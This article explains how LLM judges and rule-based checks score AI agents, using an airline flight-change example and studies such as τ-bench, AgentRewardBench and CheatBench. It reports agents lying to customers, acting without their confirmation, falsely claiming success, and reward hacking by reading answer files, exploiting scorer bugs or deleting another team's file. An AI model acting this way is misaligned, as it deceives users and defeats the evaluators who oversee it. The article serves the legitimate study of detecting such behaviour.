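# LLM-judge scores and rule-based checks for evaluating, selecting and training AI agents

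## How agents are scored, and the three uses of a score

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. It might search a database, run code or fill in a web form, then use the result to choose its next action. People are too slow and too expensive to grade every run, but two kinds of automatic scorer can take their place. A *rule-based check* is a deterministic program, such as a unit test, a database comparison or a string match. A *judge* is a language model that reads and grades the agent's work, following instructions about what to look for.

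Evaluators often use both rule-based checks and an LLM judge on the same work because they fail in different ways. A rule-based check tests only what its author thought to include. An LLM judge can assess a whole conversation but can misread it.

### One flight change, scored twice

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline whose customer-service agent books, changes and cancels flights. The agent can read and edit the booking database only through a fixed set of tools, a second language model plays the customer, and a written handbook sets out what the agent may do. (The benchmark calls the handbook a policy, but in reinforcement learning that word means the model being trained.) Before making any change, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer. Basic economy flights cannot be changed, and other flights can be changed only if the origin,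 destination and trip type stay the same. The booking tool does not enforce these flight-change rules, so it will make a forbidden change if the agent requests one.

Suppose a customer with an ordinary economy ticket asks for the cheapest later flight that day and names a credit card. The agent finds three later flights with seats, moves the booking to the cheapest, and charges the card. It then tells her the fare difference and falsely says this was the only later flight with seats. It never read the details back to her or waited for her to confirm before making the change.

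τ-bench's rule gives this run full marks. It compares the final database with the one correct end state, looks for required strings (a price, say) in the agent's messages, and multiplies the two results, so the reward is 1 if both hold and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues concede that a reward of 1 may be necessary without being sufficient, and their own example is an agent that acts without the customer's confirmation. A judge with the conversation, the handbook and the flight search in front of it has what it needs to catch both the missing yes and the false remark.

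The rule can also fail a run that a reader might defend. On τ²-bench, the successor benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 faced a customer who wanted to move a basic economy flight, and the expected answer was a refusal. The Decoder reported that the model found it could upgrade the ticket first, since every passenger may change cabin, and then change the flight under the rules for the new fare. The benchmark scored that as a failure. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the behaviour disappeared once the handbook stated that the intent was to block every path to a modification. The airline has to decide whether the workaround is good service or an evasion of the fare rules, and until it does, there is no correct score for a program or a judge to give. The answer key can also be wrong. According to *J-tau* (2026), τ-bench still contains unsolvable tasks, and tasks with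 more than one defensible end state, even after revisions.

### What a scorer reads and what it returns

A *trajectory* is the full record of one run. For web agents, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a sequence that alternates the agent's observations with its stated reasons and actions, and ends with a final observation.

A judge rarely receives all of this in raw form. A function must first convert the trajectory into text or images that fit in a prompt, and Lù and colleagues describe options from a bare list of actions to summaries by another model. If the conversion leaves out the flight search, the judge cannot detect that the remark about seats was false.

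An agent's own account is a poor substitute for checking what it did. In its engineering guide to agent evaluations, Anthropic says that an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked" should be judged by whether the reservation exists. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues argue that checking the final state is not enough and that evaluators must examine the entire trajectory, partly because agents with access to tools can take shortcuts.

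A *rubric* breaks the judge's task into written criteria, often weighted, that the judge marks as met or not met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a common way to add them up. Each criterion *k* has a weight *w*, positive for something desirable and negative for a fault, and the judge returns *g* = 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it does not:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

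A rubric for the flight change might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets an explicit yes before the change | +4 | No | 0 of 4 |
| States the correct fare difference | +2 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Charges the card the customer named | +1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Tells the customer something false | −3 | Yes | 0 of 3 |

The run scores 3 out of 10, or 0.3, whereas the database check gave it 1. The 0.3 depends a good deal on the choice of weights. With four equal weights, the same verdicts give 0.5.

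A *reward model* is a scorer that developers train on examples to return a number. The examples are usually pairs of answers in which a person has picked the better one. Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that one preference label combines every quality of an answer, and that changing the criteria can mean collecting the preferences again. With a prompted judge, the evaluator changes the criteria by editing the instructions.

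Any of these scorers can give the whole run one score, which is called *outcome scoring*, or grade each step, which is called *step-by-step scoring* or process supervision. With step-by-step scoring, the agent's flight search could get full marks and the unconfirmed booking none. Both rules and judges can be used either way. For example, a program could check that a message containing "yes" comes before every change to the database, and a judge could read only the last message. An *outcome label*, by contrast, is a fact that emerges after the run and shows whether the work served its purpose. For the flight, it might be that the customer travelled and never disputed the charge, and for a code change, that the project's maintainers merged it.

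### Counting a scorer's mistakes

Suppose experts read 100 runs of the airline agent and find 60 of them good. A scorer then grades the same 100 without seeing the experts' verdicts.

| | Scorer passes | Scorer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really good | 48 (true positives) | 12 (false negatives) | 60 |
| Really bad | 12 (false positives) | 28 (true negatives) | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

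*Precision* is the share of passed runs that are actually good, and *recall* is the share of actually good runs that the scorer passes. Both are 48 of 60, or 80%. The scorer gets 24 runs wrong, but the 60% success rate it reports is correct because its 12 false positives and 12 false negatives cancel.

A stricter scorer might pass only 30 runs, 29 of them good, which gives it a precision of 97% and a recall of 48%. It would report a success rate of 30%, half the true figure, so publishing that number would be badly misleading. But a developer choosing runs for another model to imitate should prefer this scorer, because one in 30 of the chosen runs would be bad instead of one in five. Lù and colleagues made precision their main measure of a judge for this reason.

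Whether an agent did well is also a human judgment. A second expert labelled part of Lù and colleagues' data, and the two experts agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

### Reporting, selecting, training

The simplest use of a score is to report how good a system is. An evaluator runs the agent on a fixed set of tasks and publishes the average, without changing the agent. Averaging over more runs reduces the effect of random errors, but not of errors that lean in one direction or favour one agent over another. The effect of scoring errors also depends on the statistic reported. Yao and colleagues propose pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on *all* of *k* attempts at a task, since a customer-service agent has to be reliable. A scorer that wrongly fails 5% of good runs takes 5 points off a perfect agent's average, but it lowers pass^8 to about 66% if the errors are independent.

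Developers also use scores to choose among runs, prompts, models, or checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). In *best-of-n selection*, an agent produces *n* candidates and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. Choosing the highest score favours candidates the judge has overrated as well as good ones.

In training, the score decides how the model itself changes. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The *policy*, meaning the model in training, attempts one task *G* times, and a scorer gives each run a reward *r*. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each run did than its siblings, a quantity called the advantage:

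$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Under outcome scoring, every token (word or word fragment) that the model wrote in run *i* receives the same advantage. The update makes tokens from above-average runs more probable and tokens from below-average runs less probable, within a limit on how much the model can change in one update. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies this formula to tool-using runs with a rule-based reward, but a judge's score can be used instead.

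Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences between a judge's scores. Suppose a rule gives four attempts at the flight change scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The advantages are about +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. If a judge gives four equally good runs 0.82, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80, the advantages are the same. A gap of 0.02, which may be pure noise, then affects training as strongly as the gap between success and failure. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias more generally: advantages grow on questions where nearly all the answers score alike. Subtracting the mean, however, removes any error that is the same for every run. A judge that adds 0.1 to every run would inflate a published average but leave the training updates unchanged. How well a judge suits one use therefore doesn't by itself show how well it suits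 another.

### From chat answers to training rewards

LLM judges came into wide use with chat assistants, where a question can have many good answers and string matching can't recognize them all. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to 80 two-turn questions, then checked its verdicts against votes from 58 people, most of them graduate students. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

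That figure depends on which cases are counted. When Zheng and colleagues excluded ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict after the two answers swapped places, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time on the first turn of each conversation, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With those cases included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement by chance would be 50% in the first count and 33% in the second. *Kappa* measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Given those chance levels, kappa between GPT-4 and people is roughly 0.7 in the first count and 0.5 in the second.

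By 2024 researchers were using LLM judges to score agents. Lù and colleagues cite a test by Pan and colleagues on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, in which the best of four judges agreed with the benchmark's own rule on 80.6% of runs. That figure is an imperfect measure of the judge's accuracy, because Lù and colleagues found that such rules tend to miss real successes.

In 2025, researchers began using rubrics to train models, though Wolfe points out that some safety training had already drawn its reward from written criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gave each prompt its own checklist, had a judge score answers against it, and used the scores as rewards in GRPO. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) use rubrics written by human experts both to grade models and to train them. They work for Surge AI, which sells such data, so they have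 an interest in the result. But an agent they trained on rubric rewards in a simulated company gained 7.4 points on τ²-bench, which doesn't use their rubrics. They also warn that reinforcement learning efficiently finds and exploits noise in a judge's scores.

In the 2023 data, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two models being compared were close and nearly 100% when they were far apart. Best-of-n selection may be closer to the harder case, because it usually means choosing between runs of the same model. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two similar answers from one model and then swapped their order, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. They also padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list already in the text. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. Those judges are old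 now, but a similar flaw could persist in a judge for a long time without affecting its reported average agreement, because ordinary chat answers seldom repeat their own lists. Training on that judge's score, however, would reward the padding every time it appeared. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement on answers that nobody had selected or trained to please the judge, so their results don't show how much of that agreement would remain once the judge picks the winner or supplies the reward.

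## Choosing what to check by rule and what to give to a judge

In the airline example, a judge could catch the missing "yes" and the false remark, which the database check did not. But a judge grading the whole run would also have to decide things that a program can check better, such as which card was charged. To avoid that, an evaluator can sort the criteria into those to check by rule and those to give to a judge before building either scorer.

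### Sorting the criteria

Choosing between a rule and a judge starts with breaking the task into narrow statements that are each either true or false for a given run, such as "The agent charged the card the customer named." A statement like "The agent handled the change properly" is too broad to assign to any scorer.

The evaluator then asks whether the run's record holds the relevant facts in a form a program can compare, such as a database field, a number or the order of two events. If it does, a rule should check the statement. A rule returns the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run, and anyone who disputes a result can read the code.

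A statement goes to the judge if a correct run could satisfy it in many different words, or if it depends on what somebody meant. Statements about *how* the agent reached its result often need both a rule-based check and a judge. A program can find the event, such as a change to the database, and the judge can interpret the conversation around it.

Some policy questions must be settled before a rule or a judge can score an agent on them, such as whether the agent may upgrade a basic economy ticket in order to change the flight. Once the airline has decided, the evaluator can write the decision into a rule.

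For the flight change, the result might look like this:

| Criterion | Scorer | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket was not basic economy when the conversation began | Rule | The original booking and the fare rules |
| Origin, destination and trip type stay the same | Rule | The old and new bookings |
| The new flight is the cheapest later one that day | Rule | The new booking and the flight search |
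| The named card paid | Rule | The payment record and the task |
| The agent changed nothing else | Rule | Every database change and the request |
| The customer agreed to the details before the change | Both | The order of events, then the meaning of her reply |
| The agent told her nothing false | Both | Its claims and the database |
| The explanation was clear | Judge | The conversation |

Some criteria need both a rule and a judge, such as whether the customer agreed to a booking change. A program that searches for the word "yes" would pass "Yes, I see, but don't book it yet" and fail "Go ahead". But a program can check that the customer sent a message after the agent listed the details and before the booking changed. The judge then only has to read that message and decide whether the customer accepted the details.

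A judge and a program can split the work of checking the false remark in a similar way. The judge picks out the claim that only one later flight had seats, and the program counts such flights in the search results and finds three. The judge then doesn't have to search a long record for a number, and a person can check each step separately.

### Rules and judges on the same web runs

Lù and colleagues measured how often each kind of scorer goes wrong. They collected 1,302 trajectories from web agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The 351 tasks came from five benchmarks and included shopping on simulated websites, office work on the business platform ServiceNow, and research on the open web. Six experts labelled the trajectories for success, side effects and repeated actions. The researchers then compared 12 judges and the benchmarks' official rules with the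 experts' labels on the 1,106 trajectories set aside for testing.

| Scorer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, reading the accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seeing a screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, reading the accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge that reads summaries | 52.5% | 82.4% |

An *accessibility tree* is a text outline of a page's buttons, links and other elements, of the kind screen readers use. No judge reached 70% precision, so more than three in ten of the runs each judge passed were failures. These judges date from 2025 and ran on models that have since been replaced, so their scores are not a guide to what a judge built today would achieve.

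The rules were stricter, and they missed nearly half of the real successes. In one WebArena task, a user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that names Acadia National Park in a full sentence fails because the rule accepts only the park's name on its own. The criterion is about meaning, but the benchmark checks it with a string match.

The rules did best where they could check a program's well-defined state. On WorkArena, a set of basic ServiceNow tasks, they had 100% precision and 91.9% recall, slightly better overall than the GPT-4o judge. On AssistantBench, where agents look up answers on the open web, the rules had 25.0% precision and 12.5% recall, while the same judge had 77.8% precision and 87.5% recall. That sample had very few successes, so the exact figures mean little. Rules can also do poorly on structured software. On WorkArena++, which sets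 longer tasks on the same platform as WorkArena, their recall was only 38.5%, perhaps because longer tasks leave more room for acceptable variations that the rule writers didn't foresee.

### What the errors do to a success rate

Precision and recall together determine the success rate that a scorer reports:

$$\text{reported rate} = \frac{\text{true rate} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

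Suppose an agent succeeds on 300 of 1,000 runs, a true success rate of 30%. Given the figures above, the official rules would pass 168 of those successes and 32 failures, for a measured success rate of 20%. The GPT-4o judge would pass 249 successes and 108 failures, for a measured rate of 36%. The rules would understate the agent's success rate by 10 percentage points, and the judge would overstate it by about 6.

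The size and direction of the error also depend on how often the agent truly succeeds. In this example, the judge passes about 15% of failed runs. If that share and the judge's recall stayed the same, it would report a 22% success rate for an agent that truly succeeds 10% of the time, and 56% for one that succeeds 60% of the time. Its scores would be too high for weak agents and slightly too low for strong ones. An evaluator can correct for such errors with a sample of human labels, but not by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

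The errors can lead both a rule and a judge to rank the wrong agent first. On WebArena, the experts found that GPT-4o outperformed Qwen2.5-VL, by 42.3% to 33.3%. The official rules put Qwen2.5-VL ahead, by 29.5% to 25.6%, and so did the GPT-4o judge, by 52.6% to 50.0%. Both also reversed the experts' ranking of the two agents on WorkArena++.

### What the judges missed

The judges were much worse at spotting side effects, which Lù and colleagues defined as unnecessary actions that could have unintended consequences. For example, an agent that buys several irrelevant products has caused side effects even if it also buys the right one. The judges' precision on this question ranged from 6.6% to 14.1%. The recall figures imply that the experts marked about 72 of the 1,106 test runs, or 6.5%, as having side effects, so a judge that flagged every run would have had a precision of 6.5%. GPT-4o reading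 the accessibility tree had a precision of 7.7%, which is only slightly better. It caught 91.7% of the runs with side effects, but it flagged roughly 860 runs, more than three quarters of the total.

Part of the trouble may be the question itself, since many harmless actions *could* lead to side effects. In the airline example, a program can list every database change and compare it with the customer's request, which is why a rule checks that the agent changed nothing else. This rule covers only the systems whose changes the evaluator records.

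Showing the judge more of the run didn't reliably help. Lù and colleagues gave a judge built on GPT-4o mini the agent's actions and stated reasoning, and varied what it saw of the final page:

| View of the final page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

The judge had higher precision with the screenshot alone than with the screenshot and tree together, and Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracted it. But the differences are small. Even without seeing the final page, the judge came within four points of the best precision, which suggests that it drew much of its evidence from the agent's own account.

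That account was sometimes wrong. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge accepted the statement. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge marked the purchase as complete. A check of the shop's database would have shown that no order had been placed.

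*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents a judge called WebJudge. It first lists the task's requirements. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the most relevant ones. Finally, it uses the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the run succeeded. It doesn't read the agent's reasoning or final answer. Xue and colleagues left out the final answer because agents often made false claims in it.

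They tested WebJudge on Lù and colleagues' runs and measured how far each scorer's success rates were from the experts', averaged over agents and three of the benchmarks:

| Scorer | Average gap from the experts |
|---|---|
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 5.9 points |
| Lù and colleagues' GPT-4o judge | 8.1 points |
| Official rules | 9.8 points |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 10.5 points |

WebJudge with OpenAI's o4-mini had the largest gap, but its precision was 82.0%, close to that of the official rules and well above the 73.7% of WebJudge with GPT-4o. It made few false passes but rejected many good runs, so it is better suited to picking runs for training than to reporting a success rate on these benchmarks.

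Even that advice doesn't carry over to other tasks. When Xue and colleagues ran six agents on 300 tasks on live websites, the o4-mini version of the judge was off by 3.8 points on average and the GPT-4o version by 7.8. An evaluator has to measure a judge's errors on runs like the ones the judge will score.

### When the tests are wrong

In Lù and colleagues' data, official rules mostly made agents look worse than they were. In coding, the usual rule is a set of unit tests, which sometimes reject correct solutions and sometimes accept wrong ones. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real bug report from a software project and runs tests on its fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, just over a quarter of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose the problems most likely to be faulty,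 but even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. Its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks, also found flawed tests.

The audit of SWE-bench Verified also found that leading models had seen some of its problems in training. A model could therefore produce a correct fix from memory, which the tests cannot detect. Passing the tests also does not mean that a project's maintainers would accept the code.

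Agents can also get a passing score without doing the work. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without improving what it was meant to measure. A team at Berkeley got perfect scores on agent benchmarks without solving the tasks.

Models cheat on benchmarks without any prompting from researchers. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited each run. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Cheating included looking up published solutions and reading answers from the evaluation's own files. If only honest solutions count, the benchmark's rule had a precision of about 63%, because it correctly checked whether the agent had the right answer but not how the agent got it.

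A score can then depend mainly on how the evaluator treats cheating. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation research organisation METR, described models exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code to get impossibly high scores. METR also estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, it put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. METR had warned in May that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so only the lowest figure is within the range it can measure well.

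### How often agents exploit the scorer

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety in September 2026) tested nine current agents on ten kinds of work, including mathematics, coding and writing. In most of the tests, the task makes clear that the agent should do its own work, and the researchers plant a clue that leads to an answer or some other forbidden help. An agent counts as cheating if it tries to use the help, but not if it only notices the clue. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. These rates aren't strictly shares of runs, because one of the ten categories, flattery of the user's views, is scored by how far the agent's estimates shift.

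Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, reported in December that certain Anthropic and OpenAI models had the lowest reward-hacking rates in its own tests, between 0.7% and 9.5%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI developers, but says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps editorial control over the results.

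Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives Gray Swan's rates for individual models, three of which also appear in CheatBench:

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 had a far lower rate than the other two models on both tests, which is some evidence of a real difference between them. But the rates depend heavily on the test. GPT-6 Astra's rate was at or below 9.5% in Gray Swan's announcement and 47% on CheatBench. Rates also vary by task within CheatBench. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 100% of its knowledge-work runs and 2% of its board games. In software engineering, the category closest to SWE-bench, three agents never cheated, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated on 68% of tasks.

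The software around the model also affects the rate. When Phan and colleagues moved Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta's own agent program to a general-purpose one, its average rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. They caution that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted.

On matched tasks, Phan and colleagues found that the 2025 models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discovered fewer of the planted clues than newer models did and acted on fewer of those they found. Lù and colleagues' agents ran on even older models. The official rules' precision may therefore be lower than 83.8% for current agents wherever a rule leaves a shortcut open.

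### Checking how the agent got its result

Telling agents not to cheat helps, but other checks are still needed. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, yet eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more under at least one of the stricter prompts. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that reminders such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage the problem. In CheatBench's tests, though, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after such a reminder.

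A rule can catch some exploits when the task is designed to expose them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks whose public data contain a shortcut, then scores their models on both the public data and held-out data without the shortcut. A model that does much better on the public data has probably used the shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* uses coding tasks that an agent can pass only by exploiting the tests, so any pass reveals an exploit. Phan and colleagues object that when tests contradict each other, an agent may repair them and openly report the change. A rule would count the repair as an exploit, but a judge that reads the agent's explanation might not.

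*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching agents that exploit programming tests, and checked each against human review: extra hidden tests, a program that detects edits to the test files, and an LLM judge. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. This supports using a judge to catch test exploitation, but the program is still useful because it can establish whether a file changed without relying on the agent's account.

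People still need to read some of the runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviews runs by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a set of AISI's cybersecurity tests took shortcuts or broke explicit rules, and that GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time.

For the airline agent, the easiest protection is to keep the expected end state and the scoring program where its tools can't reach them. A rule can then flag any run whose log shows access outside the booking system, and a judge can read the flagged runs to distinguish harmless exploration from an attempt to find the answer. If the judge or a human reviewer confirms an attempt, the evaluator can cancel the run's score.

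## Setting up a judge and measuring its agreement with people

Three of the airline's criteria need a judge: whether the customer agreed to the change, whether the agent told her anything false, and whether its explanation was clear. The evaluator must choose what the judge reads, how many questions to put in one prompt and how many times to ask them. These choices can matter as much as the choice of model, and the evaluator tests them by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's.

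### What the judge reads

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, compared three judges that decide whether a web agent completed its task. They built one, the Universal Verifier. The others were WebJudge and the judge that comes with WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks.

| Judge | Screenshots it reads | Reads the actions? | Reads the final answer? |
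|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | All, or the last 30 if there are too many | No | Yes |
| WebJudge | Those most relevant to the task | Yes | No |
| Universal Verifier | Those most relevant to each criterion | Yes | Yes |

The Universal Verifier writes a rubric from the task alone. After the agent's run, it rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and keeps the few most relevant to each. It then scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions and then with the screenshots, which override anything the agent claimed. In one run, the agent had to find a magazine's top-rated face wash and buy it on Amazon. The screenshots revealed that the agent had written the brand name Cardon as "Caron", and the agent lost a point for the error.

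In one comparison, all three judges ran on GPT-5.2 and graded the same 106 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. Kappa with the human labels was 0.58 for the Universal Verifier, 0.36 for WebVoyager's judge and 0.31 for WebJudge, so a strong model did not make up for a weaker design. The comparison doesn't show which part of the design helped. The Universal Verifier also uses a rubric, which the other two lack, and makes a separate pass to look for side effects. Rosset and colleagues informally estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the improvement in kappa during development.

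Some newer models can read a whole trajectory at once. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test agents on long desktop tasks, each divided into about nine subgoals that the agent must complete in order. They first asked the judge about every step and every subgoal separately, which could take thousands of calls for one run. Next they asked about one step at a time and told the judge which subgoals the earlier steps had targeted. Finally they sent the whole trajectory, which could include hundreds of screenshots, in one request. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle requests of that size.

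The best of these judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the human labels on whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time. A second person matched them 95.6% of the time. The judge was much worse at telling whether a subgoal was feasible at all, for instance when the task called for a menu option that didn't exist. On that question its macro-F1 was 61.9, against 91.6 for a person. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for "yes" answers with the F1 for "no" answers.)

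Extra reasoning didn't help the judge assess whether subgoals were feasible. People labeled 15.3% of the subgoals infeasible at the steps where the agent attempted them. GPT-5.6 Sol labeled 9.7% infeasible with no reasoning and only 5.1% at its maximum reasoning setting. Wang and colleagues point out that an observer can't always tell a missing menu option from one that the agent hasn't found yet.

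However, an evaluator who built the environment often knows the answer and can give it to the judge. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did this for phone agents that handle vague requests such as booking "my usual restaurant". The agent has to work out some details from the user's history and ask about others. The judge sees the user's full profile and the hidden answers, so it only has to check whether the booking matches them. It agreed with people on 95.7% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.89.

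The airline can do the same by giving its judge a list of the database changes along with the conversation, the handbook and the flight search.

### One overall grade or separate criteria

A judge that gives one overall grade has to decide what matters and how much, and it may decide differently from one run to the next. Separate criteria fix those decisions in advance, but only if the rubric is sound. Rosset and colleagues found several recurring faults in rubrics that a model had written:

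- Some criteria demanded things that the task never asked for.
- Some overlapped, so an agent lost points repeatedly for one mistake. In the airline example, an agent that picks the wrong flight may also quote the wrong fare difference.
- When the model wrote and scored the rubric in a single call, it fitted the criteria to what the agent had done.
- Some criteria applied only in certain conditions. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones when the shop has no organic, only one of the two criteria should count.

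They also score the agent's conduct separately from the result. The *process score* is the share of available points the agent earned for carrying out the task well. The *outcome score* is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login wall can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. With a single grade, the judge would have to either give a high score to an agent that left the user with nothing or penalize it for something it couldn't control.

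Judges make mistakes on narrow criteria too. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built RuVerBench to measure how often they do. Each of its 2,458 items pairs an agent's output with one criterion and a human verdict on whether the output meets it. Of these items, 1,615 concern research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens, and 843 concern coding trajectories averaging about 49,000.

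In one item, a user asks a coding agent to paste a secret key. The agent's hidden instructions forbid it to reveal secrets or mention this rule. It refuses but cites the rule as its reason. To meet the criterion, the agent must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The judge passed the run because the agent had kept the key secret, which the criterion doesn't cover.

Peng and colleagues found two common errors. Judges accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, and they added requirements that the criterion didn't contain, such as particular wording. An evaluator can reduce both by writing down what counts as a pass. For the airline, the criterion might read: "The customer accepted after the agent listed the flight, the fare difference and the card. Any wording counts as acceptance, but silence or a new question does not."

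A judge can be wrong about a single criterion and still be right about the overall result. An iPrefBench task has about five criteria, and the agent succeeds only if it meets all of them. If the judge were right on each criterion 95.7% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all five right on only about 80% of tasks, but it agreed with people about overall success on 97.0%. Most agents failed most of the tasks, and once an agent has clearly failed one criterion, a mistake on another can't change the overall result. With a weighted average, every wrong verdict on a criterion changes the score.

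### One run at a time or two side by side

A judge can grade each run alone or compare two and pick the better one. A comparison can reveal small differences that separate grades would miss, but it doesn't show whether either run is acceptable. If both agents charged the wrong card, the judge still picks one as better. The judge also has to read two runs instead of one, so comparing two average coding trajectories from RuVerBench would take about 100,000 tokens.

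A judge comparing two runs can also have *order bias*, a tendency to favor the run shown first or the run shown second. Suppose two agents are equally good and the judge picks the first run 60% of the time. If one agent's run always comes first, that agent wins 60% of the comparisons. Shuffling the order brings its expected share back to 50%, but doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable.

To control for the order in which a judge sees two runs, evaluators usually ask it twice, reversing the order the second time, and count a win only if the same run wins both times. They then have to report how many pairs had no consistent winner, because leaving out those pairs and ties raised GPT-4's reported agreement with people in Zheng and colleagues' data. Scoring each run on its own removes the effect of run order, although the order of the criteria in the prompt might still affect the scores,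 which evaluators can check by shuffling the criteria.

*Length bias*, a preference for longer answers, affects both methods, and swapping the order of the answers does not cancel it. An evaluator can measure it with a version of Zheng and colleagues' padding test, by adding a paragraph that repeats what the agent said to runs the judge has already graded, then having the judge grade them again. Verdicts on factual criteria should not change. If any do, the evaluator can narrow the criteria or limit how much the agent may write.

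The evaluator can also correct for length bias by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the difference in length and from which agents are competing, then reporting the predicted preference for answers of equal length. But longer explanations are sometimes better, so the regression may remove a real advantage along with the bias. The evaluator needs human labels on both long and short runs to tell the two apart.

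### Wording, batching and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues tested two changes to the judge's instructions on a fifth of RuVerBench. A flexible prompt told the judge to accept equivalent wording, and a strict prompt demanded explicit and complete satisfaction of the criterion. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of good items that the judge passes and the share of bad items that it fails. The changes on coding trajectories, in points, were:

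| Judge | Strict prompt | Flexible prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | −5.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 |
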